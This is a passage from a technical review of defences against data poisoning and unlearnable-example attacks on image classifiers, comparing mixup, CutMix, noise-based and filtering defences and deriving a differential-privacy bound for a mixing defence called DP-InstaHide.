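which is close to zero if the network gets a and b right. A pocket of "dog" around the otter would break this straight line, and mixup penalises it.

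A real target will almost never lie on such a line. Blends of training images fill a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space, and a pocket can survive between them. The poisons are training images too, so mixup also spreads their label along the lines that start from them. When poisons surround the target, linear behaviour may even help the attacker, because Convex Polytope relies on it. If the victim trains only the last layer, there is no pocket in feature space to remove, because that layer has flat decision boundaries.

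One way to test this argument is to have the attacker train with mixup as well. If mixup protects by making the network smoother, it should still work, because it shouldn't matter which network the attacker used to compute the poisons. If it protects mainly because the attacker prepared for a different network, most of the protection should disappear.

### Collisions and polytopes

Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing against Poison Frogs and Convex Polytope in 2021, with 20 trials each. They followed a common poisoning benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues published in 2020. On that benchmark, both attacks succeed 0% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so the high success rates Borgnia and colleagues reported without a defence suggest that they used the setting with frozen features.

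| Poison success rate | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 95% |
| Spectral signatures | 70% | 90% |
| Activation clustering | 45% | 75% |
| Mixup | 5% | 70% |
| CutMix | 5% | 50% |

The Poison Frogs attack fails almost completely against mixing, because each poison has to match the target's features by itself, and blending it with another image moves its features away from the target's. Convex Polytope holds up much better. Borgnia and colleagues attribute this to the polytope that its poisons form around the target in feature space, which is plausible because the poisons can still enclose the target after mixing moves them.

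### Gradient matching, with and without knowledge of the defence

The most informative experiment is Borgnia and colleagues' 2020 test against gradient matching. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs and averaged the results of 20 runs. As before, the attacker could alter at most 1% of the images, by at most 16/255 per pixel. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target the label the attacker had chosen. The adaptive attacker computed the poisons on a network trained with the victim's augmentation.

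Two of the methods they compared with mixup and CutMix involve no second image. Cutout blacks out a random patch of the picture and leaves the label alone. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, here four random cutouts, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over j: ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ; θ), y) ]

This resembles adversarial training, but it uses the worst of four random changes instead of the worst perturbation within the limit.

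The comparison also includes differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in which the defender clips the gradient to a maximum length at each step and adds random noise, so that a small group of images has less influence on the weights. The usual method clips each image's gradient separately. Borgnia and colleagues' 2021 paper describes clipping only the average over a batch, which limits each image's influence less.

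| Defence | Success, oblivious attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noisy gradients, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Noisy gradients, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

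With four-image mixup, only one attack in 20 succeeds when the attacker is oblivious to the defence, but more than half succeed when the attacker trains a network with the same mixing. Two-image mixup also loses most of its advantage against the second attacker. Smoothness alone can't explain the difference, because the victim's network is equally smooth in both cases. Much of the protection must have come from the oblivious attacker's use of a network trained without the same mixing.

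Among the augmentations, MaxUp and four-image mixup defended best against the adaptive attacker but also reduced accuracy the most, by six and almost five percentage points respectively. These losses are hard to reconcile with the title of the 2020 paper, which includes the phrase "without an accuracy tradeoff". The loss might shrink with longer training, since 40 passes is short and Zhang and colleagues found that mixup gains most from long training, but these experiments do not test that.

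### How much twenty runs can settle

A success rate from 20 runs is a rough estimate. If the true rate is p, the chance of at most one success in 20 runs is

(1−p)²⁰ + 20·p·(1−p)¹⁹

If the true success rate p were 25%, the probability of at most one success in 20 attacks would still be about 2.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate after one success in 20 is about 0.1% to 25%. The intervals are 6% to 44% for four successes, 23% to 68% for nine, and 32% to 77% for eleven. Even a defence that stops all 20 attacks could have a true failure rate as high as 17%.

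Even with so few runs, two-image mixup clearly helps against the oblivious attacker (45% against 90%), four-image mixup clearly does worse once the attacker adapts, and MaxUp clearly helps in both cases. Two-image mixup's benefit under adaptive attack is uncertain. The difference between two 20-run scores near 80% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so 72% against 90% is weak evidence that the defence has any effect. On Convex Polytope, mixup's improvement from 95% to 70% is a difference of five runs and is similarly uncertain.

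Some of these results may also come from fewer than 20 runs. The 2021 paper by Borgnia and colleagues gives the same results to more decimal places, so it is a second report of the same experiment, not a replication. It gives 72.73% for two-image mixup under adaptive attack, 81.25% for cutout and 5.26% for MaxUp under oblivious attack. None of these rates is possible with 20 runs, but they match 8 successes in 11 runs, 13 in 16 and 1 in 19. With 8 successes in 11 runs, the true rate for mixup could be anywhere from 39% to 94%.

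Training several networks on each poisoned dataset reduces the uncertainty in an attack's measured success rate less than the same number of independent runs would, because runs that share a target tend to succeed or fail together. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues used ten targets and eight victim networks for each, 80 runs in all. They report a success rate of 91.25% with a standard error of 6.1 points, about twice what 80 independent runs would give.

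### What the adaptive attacker regains

To see why the attack recovers, consider the gradient that a victim computes with mixup. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so for a blend of a poison and a clean image x_c the gradient splits into two parts:

λ·∇θ ℓ(f(x̃), y_adv) + (1−λ)·∇θ ℓ(f(x̃), y_c), where x̃ = λ·(x_p + Δ) + (1−λ)·x_c

The label y_adv appears here because gradient matching takes its poisons from the class that the attacker wants the target classified as. The oblivious attacker has matched the gradient of an unmixed poison, on a network that never trained on blends. The victim's gradient comes from a blended image with a weakened perturbation, includes a second term for the other image's class, and uses weights θ that were trained on blends.

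The adaptive attacker in these experiments corrected only the weights. This raised success against four-image mixup from 5% to 55%, so diluting the poison, which happens equally in both cases, protects much less than the first column suggests. An attacker who also blended the poisons while computing them might do better, as happened with crops and flips. But in later work on a different defence, Geiping and colleagues found that simulating the defence inside the poison calculation weakened the attack, because the extra randomness degraded the gradients.

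Against CutMix, by contrast, the attack's success rate falls from 75% to 60% when the attacker adapts. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup leaves the whole perturbation in the picture at reduced strength, which a prepared attacker can exploit, whereas the attacker can't predict where CutMix will cut. This explanation is reasonable, but the results don't show that CutMix is safer. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary poisons, which succeed 75% of the time. The better of the two attacks therefore succeeds 75% of the time against CutMix and 72% against two-image mixup, a difference too small to detect with 20 runs. Even the gap between 60% and 72% is smaller than its standard error of about 15 points.

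### Noisy gradients and larger images

Noisy-gradient training was the main alternative to mixing when Borgnia and colleagues began their 2020 comparison. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues had found it the only existing defence that worked even partly, and reducing the attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. In the 2020 comparison, the weaker noise level does almost nothing. The stronger one stops the oblivious attack but lowers accuracy to 81.6%, and the adaptive attack still succeeds 40% of the time. Under adaptive attack, MaxUp has higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate than the stronger noise. Four-image mixup is about six points more accurate than the stronger noise, but adaptive attacks succeed against it more often, so neither is better overall.

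In their 2021 paper, Borgnia and colleagues make mixing look better than this by comparing 5% for four-image mixup with 86.25% for noisy gradients. The 5% is for the oblivious attack, but the 86.25% matches the 86% that their earlier table gives for the adaptive attack at the same noise level. The earlier figure for the oblivious attack was 77%, with the weak noise. The same comparison also lists 95% for spectral signatures, 90% for Deep k-NN (which compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space) and 30% for activation clustering.

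Borgnia and colleagues repeated part of the gradient-matching experiment on ImageNet to test whether the effect held for larger images. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 50% with two-image mixup and to 30% with four-image mixup. With ten trials each, the true rates for the two mixup settings could be equal. Five successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 19% to 81%, and three in ten with one from 7% to 65%. The experiment supports the general claim that mixing weakens the attack on larger images, but it gives no separate figure for an adaptive attacker.

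### Training on poisons made for the purpose

If mixing works partly by exposing the network to something like a poison, a defender could train on real poisons instead. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to do this. At each training step, the defender splits the batch at random, using about three quarters of the images to make poisons and the rest as stand-in targets. Five steps of gradient matching on the current network turn the first group into poisons aimed at the second. The network then trains on both groups with their correct labels. The defender does not need to know the real attacker's target or have any data known to be clean.

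The defence reduced the success rate of the same gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, with an attacker who had trained a network under that defence. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, a smaller drop than with MaxUp or four-image mixup in the 2020 experiments. Training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. Training against gradient matching also protected against other attacks, reducing the success rates of Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0% in the setting with frozen features.

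Geiping and colleagues treat the older augmentations as special cases of their method. If the practice attack lays a faint copy of the target over the poison, it produces the same images as mixup. Pasting in a grey patch gives cutout, and pasting in a patch from another training image and adjusting the label gives CutMix. On this view, mixup trains the network against a crude, unoptimised attack, which would explain why it gives some protection but not much against a prepared opponent.

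More optimisation does not always make a better defence. In a test with a noisy backdoor patch, training with patches optimised to do the most harm lowered the attack's success rate only from 69.9% without a defence to 62.7%. Using patches cut from other images, as in CutMix, lowered it to 25.8%. The optimisation took over six hours, while CutMix took no longer than normal training.

### Noise instead of a second image

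Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, based their defence on the fragility of poisoned images. A poisoned image needs a training gradient quite unlike the original's, and the attacker has to achieve this within a small perturbation limit. They observed that such images sit in small, sharp regions of high training loss, where a slight further change means the gradient no longer matches the one the attacker needs. Mixing moves a poisoned image out of such a region by adding another photograph. Liu and colleagues looked for a change that would do the same without disturbing what the network had learned.

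Their defence trains the network for five passes and then computes, for each image, a "friendly" perturbation e that is as large as possible without changing the output much:

minimise over e: D_KL( f(x + e) ‖ f(x) ) − γ·‖e‖₂, with e inside a limit of 16/255

D_KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and γ rewards larger perturbations. The defender adds e to the image for the rest of training, plus new random noise at every pass. In 20 trials against gradient matching at 16/255, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 0% and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes. The defence that trains on poisons also reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but took four and a half hours.

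The friendly perturbation may not be necessary. In the same paper, uniform random noise of twice the size, used alone, also gave 0% attack success and 91.6% accuracy. With the two other kinds of noise, however, adding the friendly perturbation preserved about two percentage points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not include mixup in the gradient-matching comparison, but they listed its earlier result against *Sleeper Agent*, an optimised backdoor attack that still succeeded 69.8% of the time against mixup. Their own method reduced the attack's success rate to 21.5%. When they adapted the attack to the noise, the rate rose to about 31%, an increase within the uncertainty of 24 trials.

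### Shifting baselines and uneven targets

Comparing defences across these papers is risky because attack success rates differ even without a defence. Poison Frogs succeeds 80% of the time in Borgnia and colleagues' tests and 100% in those of Liu and colleagues. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark as Borgnia and colleagues but reports 15% to 35%, depending on the perturbation limit. For gradient matching at 16/255, the undefended success rates in the three papers are 90%, 75% and 95% respectively. A defence that lets 20% of attacks succeed in one paper may therefore have faced a much weaker attack than a defence with the same score in another.

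The measured success of a targeted attack depends partly on the choice of targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, once for each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight networks for every combination. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few of the 900 combinations were close to it. The attack worked every time for 58.7% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.4%.

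They could predict much of this without running an attack, by training 100 clean networks and recording how often each test image was classified correctly during training. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on the images classified correctly most consistently and 93.8% on those classified correctly least consistently. The pattern held for a second network on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. For many targets, the attacker may therefore not need to create an elaborate pocket, because the image already lies near a boundary. A mixing method could also score well in 20 trials because its targets happened to be hard to attack. Testing every defence on the same targets would remove much of that luck from the comparison, and Geiping and colleagues did this for their 20 trials in the 2021 experiments.

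Recent defences have returned to finding and removing the poisons. The method of Han and colleagues requires an expert to have checked a few training images, by default two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisons. It compares every other image with these 22 in a feature space learned from a separate dataset, and discards those that resemble the known poisons more than the clean images. Against gradient matching at 16/255, it removed about 480 of the 500 poisons, along with some 400 clean images, and reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 5%. EPIC, an earlier filter, also reduced it to 5%, but discarded 40% of the training set.

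Clean accuracy under this method fell from 94.9% to 89.9%, about as much as with four-image mixup in 2020. The loss of images probably does not explain the drop, since accuracy fell just as far with Deep k-NN, which removed only 225. These results again come from 20 trials. In these tests, Han and colleagues compare their method with four other ways of finding or excluding suspect images, but not with any form of mixing. Their networks train for 200 passes, five times as long as those in the 2020 experiments, so it is unknown whether four-image mixup would still lower accuracy by five points with that much training, or whether half of the adaptive attacks would still succeed against it.

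## Damage spread over the whole dataset: wrong labels and unlearnable images

A targeted attack alters perhaps 1% of the training images to make the model misclassify one picture. Other damage affects much more of the training set and lowers accuracy on all images. Careless annotators may mislabel many images, or people may add faint noise to their photographs so that nobody can train a model on them. Mixup works well against random wrong labels but does little against the noise.

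### Random wrong labels

In the original mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues tested mixup against wrong labels by replacing 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. They left the test labels unchanged and trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 passes over the training data. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and was then the leading remedy for wrong labels.

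| Labels replaced | Method | Lowest test error | Final test error | Training error, real labels | Training error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Standard | 12.7% | 16.6% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| 20% | Dropout | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.26% | 83.55% |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 8 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 2.27% | 86.32% |
| 50% | Standard | 18.8% | 44.6% | 0.26% | 0.64% |
| 50% | Dropout | 14.1% | 15.5% | 12.71% | 86.98% |
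| 50% | Mixup, α = 32 | 11.3% | 12.7% | 5.84% | 85.71% |
| 80% | Standard | 36.5% | 73.9% | 0.62% | 0.83% |
| 80% | Dropout | 30.9% | 35.1% | 29.84% | 86.37% |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 32 | 25.3% | 30.9% | 18.92% | 85.44% |

In the last column, higher is better because it means the network memorised fewer of the random labels. Standard training memorised more than 99% of them. With mixup, the network's predictions differed from about 86% of them. If the random labels came from all ten classes, a network that ignored them would match about a tenth by chance, so 86% is close to no memorisation. Dropout resisted the random labels about as well but fitted the real ones less closely. With a fifth of the labels replaced, mixup's final error was 6.4%, not far above the 5.6% for the same network with standard training on correct labels.

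Stopping training early can provide some of this benefit without mixup. At 50% corruption, the error from standard training fell to 18.8% before the model began to memorise the wrong labels, so stopping then would have avoided most of the later rise to 44.6%. But choosing when to stop requires some correctly labelled images, and mixup's final error was still six points below 18.8%. Combining mixup with dropout lowered the final error slightly further, to 10.9% at 50% corruption and 24.8% at 80%.

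Mixup helps because it makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Suppose a cat photograph is labelled "truck". In standard training, the network sees the same picture with the same label at every pass and can memorise it as an exception. With mixup, the picture appears in about 400 blends over 200 passes, nearly always with a new partner and a new mixing weight. To fit them all, the network would have to recognise this particular cat in blends with hundreds of other images and predict "truck" in proportion to the cat's weight in each blend.

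If a network can detect only that a blended image contains some cat, its best prediction is the average label of all the cat images. With ten classes and a fraction r of the labels replaced at random, that average gives "cat" a weight of 1 − r + r/10 and every other class r/10. Even at r = 80%, "cat" has a weight of 0.28 and each wrong class 0.08, so the network's top prediction is still correct. This works because the errors are spread evenly across the classes. If an attacker relabelled 60% of the cats as dogs, the average label would favour "dog", and a network trained with mixup would learn the same mistake.

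Zhang and colleagues tried α values of 1, 2, 8 and 32 and got the best results with the largest two. At α = 8, about 97% of blends take between a quarter and three quarters of their content from each image, compared with half at α = 1, so the network almost never trains on a mislabelled picture that is nearly unmixed. Common training recipes use α = 0.8, so they probably give less protection than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues also found that large values left networks underfitted on ImageNet.

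### When mixup trains for too long

Mixup can also introduce label errors. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test error of a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 data began to rise after about 200 passes with mixup, but did not rise under standard training. These runs did not use random crops and flips. The rise began much later when they were used, and sooner when there was less training data. Mixup still beat standard training for the first 400 passes, so the effect matters mainly for unusually long runs or small datasets.

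The label mixup gives a blended image is only a guess. Let f_j(x) be the true probability that image x belongs to class j. Mixup assigns the blend x̃ of images x₁ and x₂ the value λ·f_j(x₁) + (1−λ)·f_j(x₂), but the correct value is f_j(x̃). The two agree everywhere only if f_j is linear. A blend of a cat and a truck might look more like a dog than like either of them, in which case the mixed label is wrong.

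Liu and colleagues worked out the consequences for a simple regression model with weights θ. If every part of the model learns at the same speed c, the weights after time t are

θ(t) = θ* + e^(−ct)·(θ₀ − θ*) + (1 − e^(−ct))·θ_noise

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the solution for correct labels, and θ_noise is the shift that the label errors cause. The second term shrinks as the model approaches the correct solution. The third grows and eventually pulls it away again, so the test error falls and then rises. In a small regression experiment, the rise came sooner when every blend used λ = 1/2. The large α values that resist wrong labels best also keep λ near one half, so they may tolerate long training least.

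Liu and colleagues avoided the rise by switching back to standard training partway through. This looks risky when some of the original labels are wrong, because standard training memorises them, but they did not test this case. Mixup alone may only delay the damage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 80% corruption, its error rose from 25.3% to 30.9% by the end of training.

### Noise that predicts the label

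Unlearnable examples have correct labels, but the network learns to read them from the added noise instead of the picture. In the simplest version, every image in class k carries the same pattern δ_k. A mixup blend of two such images is

x̃ = λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂ + λ·δ_{y₁} + (1−λ)·δ_{y₂}

and its label is λ·y₁ + (1−λ)·y₂. The patterns and the classes appear in exactly the same proportions. A linear detector that outputs 1 for its own pattern and 0 for the others therefore gives the correct label for every blend, whatever λ is. Mixup rewards networks that behave linearly between images, and this shortcut already does.

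Diluting the noise by mixing in a second image doesn't help either, because that image carries noise too. A backdoor patch on every image of the target class causes the same problem, but in one class rather than all of them. The noise covers the whole image, as some triggers do, so CutMix has no clean pieces to cut out, and cutout leaves the noise outside the blanked patch.

Many attacks compute separate noise for each image. *Availability attacks create shortcuts* reports that even this noise is almost linearly separable by class, meaning that flat boundaries can sort it by label. Artificial noise with this property worked as well as optimised noise.

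Linear separability can't fully explain why unlearnable images work, though. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some effective perturbations are no easier to separate than clean images. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images also reached more than 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks fell to about 10%. Mixup also failed against the less separable noise, so apparently a signal only has to correlate with the labels reliably enough for a deep network to find it.

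Ordinary adversarial examples can provide such a signal. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) perturbed each training image until a cleanly trained network misclassified it, but kept the original label. A picture of a dog might carry faint features that networks associate with cats, while still being labelled "dog". A new network trained on these images learned to associate those features with dogs, and then classified clean cats as dogs. It classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. Relabelling the poisoned images with the classes the first network predicted raised test accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

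### What mixing recovers

Huang and colleagues, who introduced error-minimising noise, tested it against mixing in 2021. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later compared nine attacks under common training settings. Both groups, like Fowl and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and perturbed the entire training set. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, so higher is better for the person training the network.

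| Noise | Tested by | No defence | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | Huang and colleagues | 16.4% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | Huang and colleagues | 19.9% | 19.3% | 22.4% | 58.5% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | Qin and colleagues | 20.8% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 31.1% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | Zhu and colleagues | 24.2% | 22.9% | 24.1% | 27.2% |
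| Adversarial examples | Fowl and colleagues | 7.3% | 8.1% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial examples | Qin and colleagues | 6.3% | 9.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

It would be unwise to rely on the 58.5% figure, because the two later results are much lower. Huang and colleagues trained their network for 60 passes, compared with 200 in the later studies, so it may have had less time to learn the shortcut from blended images. They also used a lower learning rate, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately. Even 58.5% is far below the 95% this network reaches on clean data.

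Results were similar for other attacks. Across the eight kinds of noise that Zhu and colleagues tested, accuracy with mixup ranged from 10.8% to 27.2%. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, mixup lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 7.9%. The noise in that test consisted of coloured blocks designed to be linearly separable. The drop would be consistent with mixup's bias towards linear solutions, but on CIFAR-10 mixup slightly raised accuracy against the same attack.

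The partial exception is an attack that changes a single pixel in each image. Accuracy rose from 14.7% without a defence to 49.3% with mixup, 53.0% with cutout and 64.7% with CutMix. A cut can remove the pixel completely, as it can a small backdoor patch, and blending can hide it under the partner image. Some training examples then no longer contain the signal, and the network has to learn from the rest of the image. Mixing therefore works much better against wrong labels, which conflict with the other images, than against a signal that agrees with the labels in every example.

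### Removing the noise

Defences that destroy the noise work far better than mixing. JPEG compression stores fine detail coarsely, so changes of a few brightness steps largely disappear. Converting images to greyscale removes noise that depends on colour. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) used these two operations to restore CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average across 12 attacks. Qin and colleagues tested both operations, along with adversarial training and UEraser-Max. UEraser-Max comes from their own group and works like MaxUp, using several strongly altered copies of each image.

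| Noise | Mixup | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 31.1% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 82.5% |
| Robust error-minimising | 43.1% | 92.3% | 85.4% | 92.4% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 15.5% | 11.0% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Autoregressive | 14.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| One pixel | 49.3% | 19.9% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 15.0% |

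Across all nine attacks, accuracy averages 32% with mixup, 81% with JPEG compression and 88% with UEraser-Max, compared with 21% with no defence. Greyscale works very well against some types of noise and hardly at all against others. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) also found that stronger augmentation alone could match adversarial training, so the weakness seems to lie in mixing itself rather than in augmentation generally.

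Compression also lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhu and colleagues measured 82.7% with the compression defence, compared with 94.5% for standard training. A result just above 80% is therefore nearly the best that this defence can achieve, and most of the remaining loss comes from the compression itself. Milder compression sometimes worked better. Raising the JPEG quality setting from 10 to 30 increased accuracy on images with error-minimising noise from 82.9% to 86.3%.

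Adversarial training works because the clean image lies within 8/255 of the published one, inside the region where the network has to give the same label. It fails against the one-pixel attack because that attack changes its pixel by much more. The defender also needs a large enough perturbation limit. In Zhu and colleagues' tests against error-minimising noise, adversarial training restored accuracy to 84.6% at a limit of 8/255 but only 52.8% at 2/255.

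*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise designed to counter adversarial training by minimising the network's loss during that training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on data with this noise, adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255 gave only 39.5% accuracy, but raising the limit to 8/255 restored accuracy to 86.0%.

### Clean images and newer attacks

Leaving a small share of the training images clean helps much more than mixing does. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the training set clean, accuracy under standard training was 86.9%, slightly above the 84.3% from training on those clean images alone. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports accuracies of 75.6% to 84.2% with 5% of the images clean, depending on the attack. Clean images have no added noise that predicts their labels, so the network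 learns from their content. Mixup cannot create clean images from a fully perturbed dataset. However, *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes an attack that remains effective with 20% clean data, and also under mixup and CutMix.

The defender can also start from a network pretrained on other data. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as a weakness of existing unlearnable examples and proposes noise that resists it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that most earlier methods assumed training from scratch. That assumption excludes the many users who fine-tune an existing model.

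Plain mixing is almost useless against newer noise. Zhu and colleagues designed noise that makes the network's features as similar as possible within each class. Accuracy was 10.8% with mixup, 10.2% with CutMix and 10.1% with cutout, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 70.6%, while compression still restored accuracy to 81.4%. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) similarly reports that JPEG compression and purification with diffusion models, which rebuild each image to remove the noise, could defeat earlier attacks that work in a single domain.

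Specialised defences may not keep this advantage. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested its noise, FUSE, against three of them. One reconstructs the images, one detects and purifies suspect data, and one projects out the most predictive simple features. With these defences, accuracy reached 91.4%, 88.0% and 65.2% respectively against error-minimising noise, but only 12.2%, 25.1% and 10.5% against FUSE.

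## Mixing plus noise: what can be proved

The results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a defence that stops those may fail against the next one. A proof could cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. In 2021 Borgnia and colleagues looked for such a proof for a defence that averages several training images and adds random noise. They used differential privacy to bound how much one image could influence the result. Their theorem holds, but it guarantees almost nothing at the noise levels they used.

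### From privacy to poisoning

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose data goes into a published result. Suppose a training method M involves some randomness, so that the same dataset can produce different networks. The method is differentially private with parameter ε_DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

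At ε_DP = 0.1, adding, removing or changing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. At ε_DP = 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7. An observer who sees the trained network therefore learns little about whether a particular photograph was in the training set, and someone who tampers with that photograph can't change the network much.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this idea into a bound. Let C be a cost that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and let J be the average of C over the randomness in training. If C is never negative and the attacker changes l examples, then

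J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−l·ε_DP) · J(clean)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity C equals the area under the curve P(C > a) as a runs upwards from 0. Changing one example can shrink each of these probabilities, and therefore the area, by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP). Repeating the argument for each of the l examples gives the bound.

For a cost that is never positive, the same argument gives J(poisoned) ≥ e^(l·ε_DP) · J(clean). This version is useful for targeted poisoning. If C is −1 when the network calls the otter a dog and 0 otherwise, the bound limits the attack's success probability to e^(l·ε_DP) times what it would be without poison. (The 2021 paper prints this exponent with a minus sign, which would make the protection grow with the number of poisons.)

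Suppose that a cleanly trained network calls the otter a dog 1% of the time and that ε_DP = 0.1. With five poisoned images, the attacker can raise this rate to at most 1.65%. Reaching 50% would take at least 40. But the attacks on CIFAR-10 in the earlier experiments changed 500 images, for which the bound lets the rate grow by a factor of e^(0.1·500), or about 5 × 10²¹, so it no longer excludes anything. To limit the factor to about 2.7 with 500 poisoned images, the defender would need ε_DP = 0.002.

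Many private training methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. Ma and colleagues proved a similar bound for these methods, but it does not rule out that an attacker with enough poisons could reduce the cost to zero.

They also attacked private learners to see how tight the bound was. One was a regression model with ε_DP = 1 that predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines. They pushed its prediction for a poor wine towards the top rating by altering the data for 100 of the wines. The bound allowed the cost to fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, but none of their attacks came close to the theoretical limit. They suggest that the bound may be loose because it ignores how the model learns, or that stronger attacks may exist.

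### InstaHide and its break

The idea that mixing protects privacy came from InstaHide, a method published in 2020. It averaged private images with each other or with public ones, then randomly flipped the sign of each pixel value in the result. The owner could hand over these scrambled images for training and keep the originals. The scrambled images looked like noise to a person, and networks trained on them lost little accuracy.

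InstaHide had no guarantee of the kind defined above, and researchers broke it within months. According to *A Privacy Threat Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the attackers trained a network to recognise when two scrambled images shared an original. They used its output to build a graph linking related images, then solved a system of equations for the originals. The attack also approximately solved a public challenge from InstaHide's creators, which consisted of 5,000 scrambled versions of 100 images. Adding ordinary data augmentation to InstaHide defeats this attack, but *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* presents another that recovers the images despite the augmentation.

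Averaging alone can't give differential privacy, because some averages are possible only if a particular image is in the dataset. Such an average has positive probability with the image and zero without it, so no finite ε_DP satisfies the definition. Adding noise solves this by making every output possible with or without the image.

### The theorem

Borgnia and colleagues replaced the random mask with noise and called the result DP-InstaHide. To make one training example, the defender picks k different images at random, averages them with equal weights and adds independent Laplace noise to every value:

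z = (1/k)·(x₁ + … + x_k) + η

Laplace noise of scale σ has a density proportional to e^(−|η|/σ), so larger values are exponentially rarer. The defender repeats the mixing and noise addition T times and trains on the results. Training can't weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the original images again.

The theorem assumes that any two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all their values. For a dataset of n images, it then gives

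ε_DP = T · max{A, B} ≤ T/(kσ)

A = log(1 − k/n + (k/n)·e^(1/(kσ)))

B = log( n / (n − k + k·e^(−1/(kσ))) )

To prove this, let p(z) be the density of one noisy blend made from the full dataset, and let q(z) be the density after removing the image x₀. A blend includes x₀ with probability k/n. If r(z) is the density of the blends that do include it, then

p(z) = (1 − k/n)·q(z) + (k/n)·r(z)

Now take a blend that contains x₀ and swap x₀ for an image that isn't in the blend. The swapped image has a weight of 1/k, so the average moves by at most 1/k. A shift of that size changes the Laplace density by a factor of at most e^(1/(kσ)), which means that r(z) lies between e^(−1/(kσ))·q(z) and e^(1/(kσ))·q(z). Substituting both limits into the formula for p(z) gives

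1 − k/n + (k/n)·e^(−1/(kσ)) ≤ p(z)/q(z) ≤ 1 − k/n + (k/n)·e^(1/(kσ))

A is the logarithm of the upper limit, and B is minus the logarithm of the lower limit. A is always at least as large as B, so A determines the result. The T blends are independent, so their ratios multiply and their logarithms add up to T·A.

The proof compares a dataset with the same dataset minus one image. A poisoner who alters an image in effect removes it and adds another, which can at most double ε_DP. The guarantee also depends on equal weights, because with the random weights of ordinary mixup, one image occasionally makes up nearly the whole blend, and the worst case is then no better than without mixing. Noise would also have to be added to the labels, unless the attacker leaves them unchanged.

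### Is the protection k times stronger?

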